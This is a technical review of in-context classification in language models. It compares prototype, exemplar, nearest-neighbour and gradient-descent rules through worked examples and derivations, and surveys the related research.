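# How well prototype classifiers describe in-context classification in language models

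## In-context classification and the simple classifiers it is compared with

A language model performs in-context classification when it labels a new item using labelled examples in its prompt, with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. For example, a user pastes in six restaurant reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", then adds a seventh without a label, and the model supplies one. This is a form of in-context learning, which *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026), a study of text classification, describes as the dominant way of adapting large language models to new tasks. According to the study, it is still unclear why in-context learning works so well.

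One simple rule for describing in-context classification is to turn every example into a list of numbers, average the lists within each class, and give the new item the label of the class with the nearest average. Psychologists call such an average a prototype. In some recent experiments, this rule reproduces a model's answers better than several rival rules do. It is much less clear what this implies about the computation inside the model, mainly because quite different rules tend to agree on most items.

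### From a prompt to a label

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In its basic training, it learns to predict the next token from the tokens before it, over an enormous quantity of text. This training does not explicitly include learning from examples, so the Stanford AI Lab calls the ability mysterious in a blog post on GPT-3, the OpenAI model whose 2020 paper made in-context learning widely known.

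Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token position. The vector for a piece of text at a given layer is the text's representation at that layer. A sentence usually has many tokens, so researchers must choose how to get a single vector for it. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, average the vectors of the sentence's tokens, and also consider using only the last token's vector. The simple classifiers in this report operate on vectors like these rather than on words.

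Information travels between positions by attention. An attention head, the component responsible, gives each earlier position i a score sᵢ for how well its vector matches the current one. It then converts the scores into weights,

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

and adds to the current vector the weighted average Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is a vector that the head extracts from position i. The conversion from scores to weights has the name softmax. It makes every weight positive and makes them all sum to one, so the result really is an average. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, point out that much of the theory of in-context learning leaves the softmax out, because the mathematics is easier without it, although the models people use have kept it. Without it the raw scores serve as weights. They can be negative and can sum to anything, so this "linear attention" produces a weighted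 sum and no longer an average.

In a model that produces text from left to right, each position can receive information from earlier positions but not later ones. The representation of the fiftieth demonstration (a labelled example in the prompt) can therefore carry information about the previous forty-nine, including their labels. A simple classifier that takes these representations as input is using data the network has already processed.

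After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can get a label from these without generating any text. In the prompts of Xiong and colleagues, each labelled sentence ends with the tag "Score:" and a 0 or a 1. For the query, the unlabelled item that the model must classify, they compare the logits of "0" and "1" just after the tag and take the token with the larger logit as the model's answer. The gap between the two logits also measures how strongly the model favours that answer. A gap of 2 means the model gives it about 7.4 times the probability of the other label.

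The label a model predicts may not come from the demonstrations. The Stanford post reports experiments in which Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the prompt with random ones, for 12 models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets. Performance barely fell. Any classifier that learned from those demonstrations would have failed, so the models must have recognised a familiar kind of task and relied on what they had learned in training. These models are now old, and the post also mentions a counterexample in which GPT-3 picked up an invented scheme that matched sports to animals and vegetables to sports, which it could only have learned from the examples. Still, the random-label result means that a test of any learning rule is cleanest when the model cannot guess the labels from the meaning of the text.

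### The rules and their formulas

Here q is the query's vector, x₁ to xₙ are the vectors of the demonstrations, and ‖u − v‖ is the distance between two vectors u and v.

The prototype rule computes, for each class c with n(c) demonstrations, the average

m(c) = (1/n(c)) Σ xᵢ, summing over the demonstrations of class c,

and picks the class for which ‖q − m(c)‖² is smallest. Another word for m(c) is centroid. For a graded answer one can put the negative squared distances through a softmax, as Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, do, so that a class becomes more probable as its average gets closer. A new demonstration x updates its class's average by m ← m + (x − m)/n, with n the new count, and after that the rule has no further use for the demonstration itself.

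An exemplar rule dispenses with averages. It compares the query with every stored example and adds up the similarities class by class:

S(c) = Σ exp(−‖q − xᵢ‖² / h), summing over the demonstrations of class c.

The classifier picks the class with the largest sum. The number h sets the kernel width, or how fast similarity falls with distance. When h is small, only very close examples contribute much, and when it is large, all examples contribute nearly equally. Psychologists use closely related formulas. In *Reconciling categorization and memory via environmental statistics*, Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang (2024) define similarity as exp(−sensitivity × distance), where distance is a weighted sum of differences on separate features, so a high sensitivity corresponds to a narrow kernel. They set the probability of answering A at S(A) / (S(A) + S(B)).

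An example from Medin and Schaffer's *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978) shows the effect of summing similarities. Their items have a few distinct features, and each mismatching feature multiplies the similarity of two items by some s between 0 and 1. Suppose one class has two stored examples, one differing from the new item in one feature and the other in three, while another class has two examples that each differ from it in two features. The summed similarities are s + s³ for the first class and 2s² for the second. The first sum is always larger; with s = 0.3, the sums are 0.327 and 0.18. An exemplar rule, which uses these sums, therefore favors the first class because one of its examples closely matches the new item. A prototype rule that measures distance to the class average feature by feature cannot separate the two classes, since the average mismatch is two features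 in both.

Nearest-neighbour rules favour close matches most strongly. The 1-NN rule finds the demonstration i with the smallest ‖q − xᵢ‖ and copies its label. The kNN rule finds the k closest demonstrations and takes a majority vote among their labels.

A linear classifier has a weight vector w(c) for each class and picks the class with the highest score w(c)·q, where the dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. (Many versions add a constant to each score.) Gradient descent finds the weights by repeated small corrections. With the usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, a correction is

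w(c) ← w(c) + (η/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ(c) − pᵢ(c)) xᵢ.

Here yᵢ(c) is 1 if demonstration i has label c and 0 otherwise, pᵢ(c) is the classifier's current probability for that label, and η is the step size. If all weights start at zero, every class begins with the same probability. Dragutinović and colleagues work out what a single correction then gives. Apart from a term that all classes share, the score of class c is

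(η/n) Σ xᵢ·q, summing over the demonstrations of class c.

This one-step classifier appears throughout the theory of in-context learning. Xiong and colleagues use an online version, which corrects its weights after each demonstration. Each correction is proportional to the error, so a demonstration that the classifier already labels correctly and confidently hardly changes the weights. A prototype, by contrast, shifts by the same formula whether the classifier was right or wrong.

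Xiong and colleagues distinguish their learning rules mainly by what each must store. After 400 demonstrations in two classes, the prototype rule needs two average vectors and two counts, and a linear classifier needs only its weights. Exemplar and nearest-neighbour rules need all 400 vectors with their labels, because any of them could be close to the next query. This difference matters a lot for people, because Devraj and colleagues cite evidence that memory for specific items fades much faster than memory for the gist. It should matter less for a transformer, since attention can reach the vectors of every earlier position in the prompt. The prototype rule's smaller storage needs are therefore a poor reason to expect a language model to use prototypes.

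Both the prototype and the exemplar rule began as theories of how people sort things into categories. Posner and Keele proposed in 1968 that people form an impression of a category's central tendency and judge new items by it. Reed's *Pattern recognition and categorization* (1972) found in four experiments that people's predominant strategy was to form a prototype for each category and compare distances to the prototypes. In support of this theory, people sorted a prototype they had never seen about as quickly and accurately as the patterns they had trained on. Medin and Schaffer answered that memory for individual examples could produce the same effect, and their exemplar theory fit the data better in four experiments of their own. In 1986 Nosofsky developed their theory into the model described in a later handbook chapter, *The generalized context model* (2012). In machine learning, Snell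 and colleagues built the prototype rule into a neural network for recognising images from a few examples. With five examples of each of five new classes, it reached 68.2% accuracy on a standard test, against 51% to 55% for two versions of matching networks, which weight stored examples by similarity. Part of the gap comes from the distance measure rather than from averaging, since using squared distance instead of cosine similarity improved both methods. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) lists as a practical advantage that a new input has to be compared only with the prototypes. Snell and colleagues trained their network so that nearest-average classification would work on its vectors, which is not an aim of ordinary language-model training.

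### Six points on a line

The rules can classify the same query differently. Suppose, for example, that each representation is a single number. Class A has demonstrations at −3, −1 and 4, class B has them at 5, 6 and 7, and the query is 3.2. The averages are 0 for A and 6 for B.

| Rule | Value for A | Value for B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (distance to average) | 3.2 | 2.8 | B |
| 1-NN (distance to closest example) | 0.8 | 1.8 | A |
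| kNN with k = 3 (votes) | 1 | 2 | B |
| Exemplar with similarity exp(−d²) (sum) | 0.53 | 0.04 | A |
| Exemplar with similarity exp(−d²/50) (sum) | 2.15 | 2.54 | B |
| Linear, one step from zero with η = 1 (score) | 0 | 9.6 | B |

The rules disagree mainly because of the demonstration at 4, which belongs to A but is far from the other two members of A and right next to B. The 1-NN rule depends on it alone, and in practice so does the narrow exemplar rule, because it supplies almost all of the 0.53. Under the wide kernel, its similarity to the query is still the highest of the six, at 0.99, but the other members of A have only 0.70 and 0.46, while those of B have 0.94, 0.85 and 0.75. The label switches from A to B as the divisor h increases past a value slightly above 6. "The exemplar rule" is therefore a family of rules, and an experiment that fixes the width in advance tests only one of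 them.

The one-step linear classifier agrees with the prototype rule here, though partly by luck. Its boundary between the classes is at 0 and the prototype rule's is at 3, so the linear classifier would label a query at 1 as B and the prototype rule would label it A. Subtracting the overall mean, 3, from all the numbers first makes the two boundaries coincide. The next section derives several such cases, including this one.

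The prototype and 1-NN rules disagree only about queries between 3 and 4.5. A researcher who tested only −2, 1, 5.5 and 8 could not tell which rule was in use, because the rules agree on all four.

Descriptive fit measures how often, or how closely, a rule reproduces the model's answers, whether or not those answers are correct. Task accuracy measures how often answers match the true labels. A rule can therefore be the best available description of a model and still be a rather poor classifier. For example, if the true label of the query is A and both the language model and the prototype rule output B, the rule's answer counts as a match for descriptive fit but as an error for task accuracy.

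### What "prototype-like" can mean

People who call a model's behaviour prototype-like may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The behavioural claim is that the prototype rule predicts the model's answers. Xiong and colleagues support it by comparing six learning rules, of which the prototype rule matched the models best. Research on people suggests some caution about such comparisons. In *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, 29 participants learned to sort cartoon animals with eight two-valued features into two species, and the researchers fitted a prototype model and an exemplar model to each person's answers. The two fits tended to rise and fall together, because an item close to the old examples of a category is usually close to their average as well. Someone who relied purely on stored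 examples would still give the prototype model quite a good fit, though the exemplar model would fit better. In the first half of learning, the two fits did not differ reliably for 66% of participants. A high fit by itself is therefore weak evidence for a rule. A better fit than the rival rules achieve is stronger evidence, and it can only come from items for which the rules predict different answers.

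The geometric claim is that a model's vector representations of items in the same class cluster around an average, far enough from the other classes' averages that a prototype rule would classify them well. This can be true even if the model doesn't use that structure to classify items. Xiong and colleagues found that more flexible linear learners could reach higher task accuracy from the same representations, so the vectors held information that the models did not fully use in their answers.

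*Fine-Grained Emotion Recognition via In-Context Learning* (2025) tests three open models on three emotion datasets. It takes the activations at the colon after "Emotion", where the next token is the label, and compares them with a vector for each emotion. The closer the match, the higher the model's probability for that emotion. The paper concludes that similarity matching drives the decision, which seems premature. The model's probabilities come directly from the final vector at that position, so states that lead to the word "sad" ought to resemble one another, at least in the later layers, whatever process produced them.

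The strongest claim is the mechanistic one, that the network computes class averages. Activations in some layer would hold the average of each class's demonstrations, and a later step would compare the query with those averages. A transformer can compute such averages, because an attention head that spreads its weight equally over the demonstrations of one class outputs the average of whatever it extracts from them. But the network's answers alone cannot establish that any head does this. In the example on the line, a network that compared the query with all six stored points under a wide kernel would also output B without computing any class average. Softmax attention seems well suited to that kind of comparison, since it weights each position by the exponential of a match score.

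Another difficulty is that Xiong and colleagues apply their rules to final-layer vectors, which can already reflect the labels of earlier demonstrations. If the network has separated the classes by some other means by that layer, a crude rule will fit its answers well but describe only the last and easiest part of the computation. They leave open which circuits carry out the updating. Answering that question requires different methods, such as reading the algorithm from the weights of small networks, or altering activations in a running model and checking whether its label changes as class averaging predicts.

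## When prototypes, stored examples and gradient descent give the same answer

A little algebra shows which queries the simple rules must agree on and where they can differ. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a single attention layer on artificial classification tasks, and this network is small enough to analyse completely. They describe its computation as gradient descent, but the same formulas also describe a comparison with class averages or with stored examples. These descriptions are much more similar than their names suggest.

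### Where the gradient-descent claim came from

The idea that transformers learn in context by gradient descent grew out of work on regression, where the answer is a number rather than a label. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained transformers on prompts of (x, y) pairs. Each y was a linear function of a 20-coordinate x, and the function changed from prompt to prompt. One of their baselines averaged the products yᵢxᵢ and took the dot product of that average with the query. Up to the step size, this gives the same prediction as one gradient step from zero weights on squared-error loss.

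In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues constructed weights that make one layer of linear attention perform exactly one step of gradient descent. They then trained such a layer on small regression problems, and its weights matched the constructed ones after a simple rescaling. The trained layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than any in training. These results are good evidence about how the layer computes its predictions, though the network was very small.

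Deeper networks fit the claim less well. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that a transformer can implement gradient descent, but the predictions of their trained 16-layer model were much closer to those of exact least squares than to those of one gradient step. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

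These results may not apply to language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the transformers in these experiments were trained only on in-context problems, while language models are trained on ordinary text. They also calculate that the hand-built construction, at the size of LLaMA-7B, would need some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros. LLaMA-7B's actual matrices are far less sparse.

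Dragutinović and colleagues study classification with cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models. Von Oswald and colleagues had not analysed classification with a logistic loss.

### One step from zero weights

Each prompt is built from five random "class vectors" on the unit sphere, the set of points at distance 1 from the origin. Every other point on the sphere gets the label of the closest class vector. The layer receives 100 labelled points, 20 per class, and then a query. It never receives the class vectors, and because they change with every prompt, the weights cannot store the answers.

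The cross-entropy correction from the previous section adds (η/n) Σ (yᵢ(c) − pᵢ(c))xᵢ to the weights w(c). Here yᵢ(c) is 1 if c is the correct class for example i and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ(c) is the classifier's current probability for class c. The difference yᵢ(c) − pᵢ(c) is the negative of the slope of the loss with respect to the score of class c.

When all the weights are zero, every pᵢ(c) is 1/C, with C the number of classes. One step then gives

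w(c) = (η/n) [Σ xᵢ over class c − (1/C) Σ xᵢ over all demonstrations].

The second sum is the same for every class, so it cannot affect the answer. The first is the class's count n(c) times its average m(c). Up to a shared term, the score for a query q is therefore

score(c) = η · (n(c)/n) · m(c)·q.

One gradient step compares the query with each class average, weighted by the class's share of the demonstrations. This is because the untrained classifier gives every label the same probability, so every example produces an error of the same size. On a second step the errors differ, and examples that the classifier still gets wrong count for more, so the plain averages no longer determine the result. Deeper networks can take these further steps. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) constructs softmax transformers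 in which each layer performs one step.

The prototype rule minimises the squared distance

‖q − m(c)‖² = ‖q‖² − 2m(c)·q + ‖m(c)‖².

Since ‖q‖² is the same for all classes, this means choosing the class with the largest m(c)·q − ½‖m(c)‖². The two rules can choose different classes, but they agree on every query if the classes have the same number of demonstrations and their prototypes have the same norm.

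This explains the six-point example of the previous section, where the two boundaries differed until the overall mean was subtracted. The prototypes there are 0 and 6, which differ in length, and centring moves them to −3 and 3, which have equal length. Centring works for any two classes of equal size, because it always makes each class average the negative of the other.

With three classes, the gradient and prototype rules may not agree even after centring. Suppose three equally large classes on a line have averages −4, 1 and 3. The gradient rule's scores are proportional to −4q, q and 3q. The largest is 3q when q is positive and −4q when q is negative, so the rule never chooses the middle class. The prototype rule assigns that class everything between −1.5 and 2. The rules can also disagree when classes have different numbers of examples. If class A has three examples with average 0 and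 class B has one example at 4, then after centring the gradient rule puts its boundary at the mean of all four examples, which is 1 on the original scale. The prototype rule puts it halfway between the class averages, at 2.

### Softmax attention as a vote of stored examples

With softmax attention the same layer can do something different. In the weights that Dragutinović and colleagues construct, the match score of example i is κ xᵢ·q for some constant κ, and the head extracts only the example's label. The output for a class is then the total attention weight on that class's examples. Multiplied by a second constant, which they write as c_η, it becomes the logit:

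score(c) = c_η · Σ exp(κ xᵢ·q) over class c / Σ exp(κ xⱼ·q) over all demonstrations.

Because every vector has length 1, ‖q − xᵢ‖² = 2 − 2xᵢ·q, so exp(κ xᵢ·q) equals exp(−κ‖q − xᵢ‖²/2) times e^κ, which cancels in the fraction. The numerator is then the exemplar rule's summed similarity S(c), with h = 2/κ, and the fraction is the class's share of the total similarity. Exemplar models in psychology use that share directly as the probability of an answer, whereas the network puts it through another softmax.

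The match is only approximate when the vectors differ in length. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) writes the exponential of a dot product as a distance-based similarity multiplied by a factor that grows with the length of each vector. A long stored example therefore counts for more than a short one at the same distance. Dragutinović and colleagues consider the unit-length assumption reasonable because most transformers normalise their vectors.

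They read the formula as gradient descent by means of a kernel. The trick is to replace each x by a much longer, possibly infinite, list of features φ(x), chosen so that φ(x)·φ(x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/h). Repeating the earlier derivation with φ(x) in place of x, one step from zero gives class c the score (η/n)S(c). To recover softmax attention they let the step size depend on the prompt and the query:

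η = c_η · n / Σ exp(−‖q − xⱼ‖²/h) over all demonstrations.

The step size is small when many examples lie near the query. Ordinary gradient descent fixes its step size before any query arrives, so this is gradient descent in a somewhat loose sense. The step size multiplies all the class scores by the same number, so it changes the model's confidence but not its choice of label.

The exemplar rule and one step of kernel gradient descent are therefore the same classifier, so no data could distinguish them. The exemplar rule also compares the query with class averages, as a prototype classifier does, but in the space of φ, because S(c) is n(c) times the dot product of φ(q) with the class's average φ(x). Saying that a model "uses prototypes" is thus incomplete without specifying which vectors it averages.

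### What happens when the kernel is wide

The exemplar rule also approaches the average-based rules when the kernel is wide, without changing the space. The derivation below is not in Dragutinović and colleagues' paper, though a closely related formula has since appeared for Gaussian data.

Write tᵢ = ‖q − xᵢ‖² for the squared distance from the query to example i. When h is large compared with the variation in these distances, the standard expansion for an average of exponentials gives

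log S(c) ≈ log n(c) − mean(t)/h + var(t)/(2h²),

with the mean and variance taken over the examples of class c. The mean splits into two parts, mean(t) = ‖q − m(c)‖² + V(c), where V(c) is the spread of the class: the average squared distance of its examples from their own average. So

log S(c) ≈ log n(c) − ‖q − m(c)‖²/h − V(c)/h + var(t)/(2h²).

In the six-point example, with the query at 3.2 and h = 50, the terms are:

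| Term | Class A (−3, −1, 4) | Class B (5, 6, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| log of class count | 1.0986 | 1.0986 |
| minus squared distance to prototype, over h | −0.2048 | −0.1568 |
| minus spread, over h | −0.1733 | −0.0133 |
| plus half the variance of squared distances, over h² | 0.0478 | 0.0042 |
| Sum | 0.7683 | 0.9327 |
| Exact log S(c) | 0.7671 | 0.9327 |

The approximation is very close, and it shows that B wins mainly because its examples are less spread out. Its smaller spread accounts for 0.160 of its advantage, and its closer prototype accounts for 0.048. A wide exemplar rule is therefore a prototype rule with a penalty for scattered classes. In this example, its boundary approaches 2.33 as its width grows, while the prototype rule's boundary is at 3. A query at 2.6 is therefore classified as B by the exemplar rule with h = 50 and as A by the prototype rule.

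The expansion fails for narrow kernels. It predicts that the answer at 3.2 switches from A to B at h ≈ 10.5, but with the exact sums the answer switches at about 6.1.

With equal class counts, all three rules now take the same form. Each chooses the class with the largest m(c)·q minus an offset that does not depend on the query:

- one gradient step: offset 0
- prototype rule: half the squared length of the class average
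- exemplar rule in the wide limit: half the average squared length of the class's examples

For two classes, the three boundaries are therefore parallel and differ only in position. On unit vectors the last offset is ½ for every class, so a very wide exemplar rule gives the same labels as one gradient step, while the prototype rule can give different labels. If the counts are unequal, log n(c) stays the same size as h grows while the other terms shrink, so an exemplar rule with an extremely wide kernel always assigns the most common label.

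Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, prove an exact counterpart for softmax attention over an infinitely long prompt whose classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped clouds of points). The attention weight on a class is proportional to the exponential of the sum of three terms: the log of the class's share of the examples, the match score of its average, and half the variance of the match scores within it. If all the clouds have the same shape, the variance term cancels, and only the averages and class shares affect how the weight divides between classes, whether the kernel is narrow or wide. On such data, a layer that uses every example can give the same labels as one that keeps only class averages. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) likewise finds that softmax and linear attention have the same infinite-context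 predictor on Gaussian contexts.

A real prompt has a finite number of examples, so a narrow kernel's predictions depend on where individual examples happen to fall. Still, the result implies that Gaussian classes of equal shape, a common choice for artificial data, are among the worst for telling these rules apart.

### What the trained layers learned

The constructions show what an attention layer could compute. To find out what layers compute after training, Dragutinović and colleagues trained linear and softmax layers on their sphere task in 2, 3, 5 and 10 dimensions, using 2,048 prompts per batch. They compared each trained layer with the matching formula and chose the formula's one or two constants by search.

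The comparison used 512 prompts and measured the loss, the probability of the correct class, and the entropy (how spread out the predicted probabilities are). It also used measures from von Oswald and colleagues, which compare the two outputs and how each output changes when the query moves slightly. Agreement on these changes is a stricter test than agreement on labels, since two rules can give a query the same label even if their outputs change differently when the query moves.

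Linear attention matched one gradient step closely in every dimension. Softmax attention mostly matched the kernel formula, with small differences in 10 dimensions, where its training had probably not finished. In 2 dimensions the sensitivities were too unstable to compute.

They also extracted two constants from the weights of a softmax layer trained in 3 dimensions, c_η = 7.15 and a match-score constant of 31.07. The formula reproduced the layer's outputs with these values, but matched them visibly worse with 5 and 25. The extracted constant corresponds to a kernel width of h ≈ 0.18, so similarity falls to about a third of its maximum at 25 degrees from the query. With five classes on the sphere, a class region of average size would extend roughly 50 degrees from its centre, so by this measure the layer learned a fairly narrow exemplar rule.

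Softmax attention classified better than linear attention on this task, and two other models help explain why. A softmax layer with its kernel fixed at h = 2, which is wide on a sphere where squared distances never exceed 4, gained little from its varying step size. Kernel gradient descent with a well-chosen width and a constant step essentially matched the full softmax layer's accuracy, but its loss was higher because it was less confident. The better labels therefore come from the narrow kernel. The varying step improves the probabilities, which is consistent with the algebra, where the step cannot change a label.

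The varying step helps because the best confidence depends on where the query is. In 3,996 two-dimensional prompts with unevenly spaced examples, Dragutinović and colleagues placed the query in either the most or the least crowded spot. Crowded spots often have several classes nearby, so predictions there should be less confident, and no constant step suited both kinds of query.

Their plots in 2 dimensions show linear attention making errors around classes that occupy short, dense arcs of the circle. To illustrate the size of the error, suppose one class fills the arc from −20° to 20° and its neighbour the arc from 20° to 140°, with equally many examples in each. The average of points spread evenly over an arc lies inside the circle, and it is shorter for a longer arc. Here the averages have lengths 0.98 and 0.83. The true boundary is at 20°, but one gradient step puts it at about 46° and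 the prototype rule puts it at about 39°. A narrow exemplar rule gets close to 20° because it uses only points near the query.

The labels in this task come from a nearest-prototype rule, with the hidden class vectors as prototypes. But the average of a class's examples estimates the middle of its region, which can be far from the class vector. A classifier that averages the demonstrations may therefore do poorly even when the true labels follow a nearest-prototype rule.

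Softmax attention does not always outperform linear attention. *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) studies a task with noisy labels in which a hidden direction divides the space into two halves. Linear attention uses the demonstrations only through the sum of yᵢxᵢ and the fraction of positive labels. In 32 dimensions, a trained softmax layer had a lower cross-entropy than the prediction for linear attention with about 5,000 training prompts, but a higher one with about 20,000. The paper leaves the reason open. A plausible one is that when the true boundary is flat, these two quantities already contain most of the useful information, so a narrow kernel adds little.

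Softmax layers in the experiments learned two different computations with similar success. Most attended to the examples closest to the query and copied their labels. Some, especially when there were few classes, attended to the most distant examples and subtracted those labels. With a wide kernel and equal class counts, the two strategies choose the same label, because exp(s) and −exp(−s) both increase approximately linearly with s when s is small. An experimenter could not then tell from the answers alone which strategy a layer had learned.

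### Averages that reproduce their own examples

In high dimensions, a model can return the wrong label it was shown for an item without having stored that item. Giving some demonstrations wrong labels and then presenting the same items as queries is therefore not always a reliable test for stored examples.

Frei and Vardi (2024), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, study a simplified linear attention layer for two classes with labels +1 and −1. Its output is

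((1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ) · (Wq),

with N the number of demonstrations and W a matrix learned in training. The sign of the output gives the label. The expression in brackets is a label-weighted mean, which for equally large classes is half the difference between the two prototypes. If W is a multiple of the identity matrix, this is exactly one gradient step from zero. Otherwise W stretches or rotates the space first. In their tasks the true class centres are μ and −μ. These have equal length, so the gradient rule and the prototype rule differ only through sampling error.

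Frei and Vardi prove that after training, this classifier can repeat the wrong label of every mislabelled demonstration and still classify new items almost as well as possible. They call this benign overfitting in context. The effect requires many more dimensions than demonstrations, and class centres that are neither too close together nor too far apart.

A prototype classifier can repeat the wrong label of a mislabelled demonstration because each example is part of the average that the classifier compares it with. Suppose there are 20 demonstrations in 1,000 dimensions, four of them mislabelled, with class centres at distance 5 from the origin, noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, and W equal to the identity. When a mislabelled example returns as the query, its dot product with itself contributes about 1,025 in favour of the wrong label. The other 19 examples contribute about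 325 against it, and random variation is only around 160, so the classifier almost always repeats the wrong label. A new item has no such term, and the classifier labels about 97% of new items correctly.

In the one-dimensional example, by contrast, the prototype rule misclassifies one of its own demonstrations. The point at 4 belongs to A, but it is 4 away from A's average and only 2 away from B's. The 1-NN rule would always return A for this point. Repeating a demonstration is therefore a good test of averaging only when the vectors vary in few directions.

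Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, trained the same classifier in 50 to 1,000 dimensions, with some runs at 1,500. In one run at 1,500 dimensions, with 20 demonstrations and a fifth of all labels flipped, including the query labels, the classifier reproduced 99% of the demonstrations' labels. It matched 80% of the query labels, which is the maximum when a fifth of them are wrong. With the class centres much closer together, these figures fell to 75% and about 50%. In this setting, the classes had to be clearly separated for the classifier to do both well.

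They also gave such tasks to GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini model as text, with the coordinates written as numbers. The models were often better at labelling new queries than at recovering a demonstration's hidden label. This result is not evidence about memorisation, because the models could not copy a label that was hidden. A direct test would leave the label in the prompt and repeat the demonstration as the query.

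### Which rules the answers can separate

The table lists when pairs of rules must choose the same label, assuming that both operate on the same fixed vectors.

| Pair of rules | When the labels agree on every query | Data that can separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar rule and one kernel gradient step | Always, for the same kernel | None |
| Prototype rule and one linear gradient step | Equal counts and prototypes of equal length | Prototypes of different length, unequal counts, a class lying between two others |
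| Prototype rule and very wide exemplar rule | Equal counts and equal spread | One compact class and one scattered class |
| One linear gradient step and very wide exemplar rule | Equal counts and equal average squared length | Classes whose vectors differ in length |
| Prototype rule and narrow exemplar rule | No general guarantee for finite prompts | Outliers, or classes made of separate clumps |
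| 1-NN and narrow exemplar rule | In the limit of zero width | A single closest example outvoted by several slightly farther ones |

With two balanced, equally spread classes and centred data, we therefore cannot tell from the labels alone whether a model uses prototypes, one gradient step or a very wide exemplar rule. With three or more such classes, the gradient step can give different labels, for example when one class lies between two others, but the prototype rule and a very wide exemplar rule still agree. Either kind of data can be evidence against 1-NN or a narrow exemplar rule if enough queries fall close to examples from the wrong class.

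Two rules that give the same labels can still give different probabilities. In the softmax layer above, the gap between two logits cannot exceed c_η, because each class's share of the similarity lies between 0 and 1. A graded prototype rule has no such limit, and its gap keeps growing as the query moves away from the boundary along the line through the two prototypes. But any rule with an adjustable scale can closely match another over a limited range of queries, so the comparison needs queries at many distances from the boundary.

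When Shen and colleagues put the same eight demonstrations from a news-topic dataset into ten different orders, LLaMA-7B's output probabilities changed. If each example has a fixed vector, gradient descent on the whole batch ignores order, and so do the prototype, exemplar and nearest-neighbour rules, so none of them can exactly describe the model from prompt to label. An online learner can depend on order because it updates after each example. The other rules can too if their input vectors come from inside the language model, where each demonstration's representation already reflects the ones before it.

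## An experiment whose labels come from the model's own activations

Xiong and colleagues derive their labels from the activations of the language model they are testing. This makes the labels hard to guess from the meaning of the sentences, so the model has to learn them from the demonstrations. They also record how the model's representations change as demonstrations accumulate, and conclude that models classify in context by reorganising those representations. Their accuracy results are convincing, but the evidence that the reorganisation produces the answers is much weaker.

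### Labels from a direction in activation space

To label a sentence, the researchers feed it to the model and take its representation h at one layer, the target layer. They choose a direction w, the task-defining axis, and compute the dot product w·h, which is the sentence's projection on w. The label is 1 if the projection is positive and 0 otherwise, so a flat boundary separates the two classes.

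One axis comes from logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier. It is fit to labels that people gave the sentences, such as whether an action is morally acceptable, so the labels from this axis stay close to a familiar category. The other seven axes are principal components, which need no human labels. Component 1 is the direction along which the sentences' vectors vary most around their average. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The experiment uses components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512. The early ones capture large differences between sentences, and component 512 captures a tiny one.

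Most components align only modestly with the logistic-regression axis, and probably few match a category that people have a word for. A model given labels from component 32 therefore can't just treat the task as moral judgement and answer from what it learned in training. The first few components prevent this less reliably, because the large differences they capture between sentences may follow topic, tone or length, which a model could easily pick up.

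The eight instruction-tuned models come from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen families and have between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Each classified sentences from ETHICS-commonsense, a dataset of short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Qwen3 4B also classified sentences from four other datasets, which cover justice, the sentiment of film reviews, grammatical acceptability and the truth of political statements. The target layers were five evenly spaced layers of each model.

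For every combination of axis and target layer, Xiong and colleagues drew 100 sequences of 500 sentences. The model predicts each sentence's label from that sentence and everything before it, and the correct label follows, so each sentence serves first as a query and then as a demonstration. A single prompt therefore gives a whole learning curve. They ran each sequence again with the 0 and 1 labels swapped, which makes 200 trials per combination and 8,000 prompts per model.

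A model that ignored the labels in the prompt would give the same answers before and after the swap. If it scored 70% in one version, it would score 30% in the other, for an average of exactly 50%. A model that averages above 50% must therefore be using the labels.

### The neurofeedback framing

In neurofeedback, a person sees a score computed from their own brain activity and tries to change it. For example, someone looking at pictures of spiders might try to lower a fear score. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to study whether language models can report and control their own activations. It introduced the labels that the later experiment uses.

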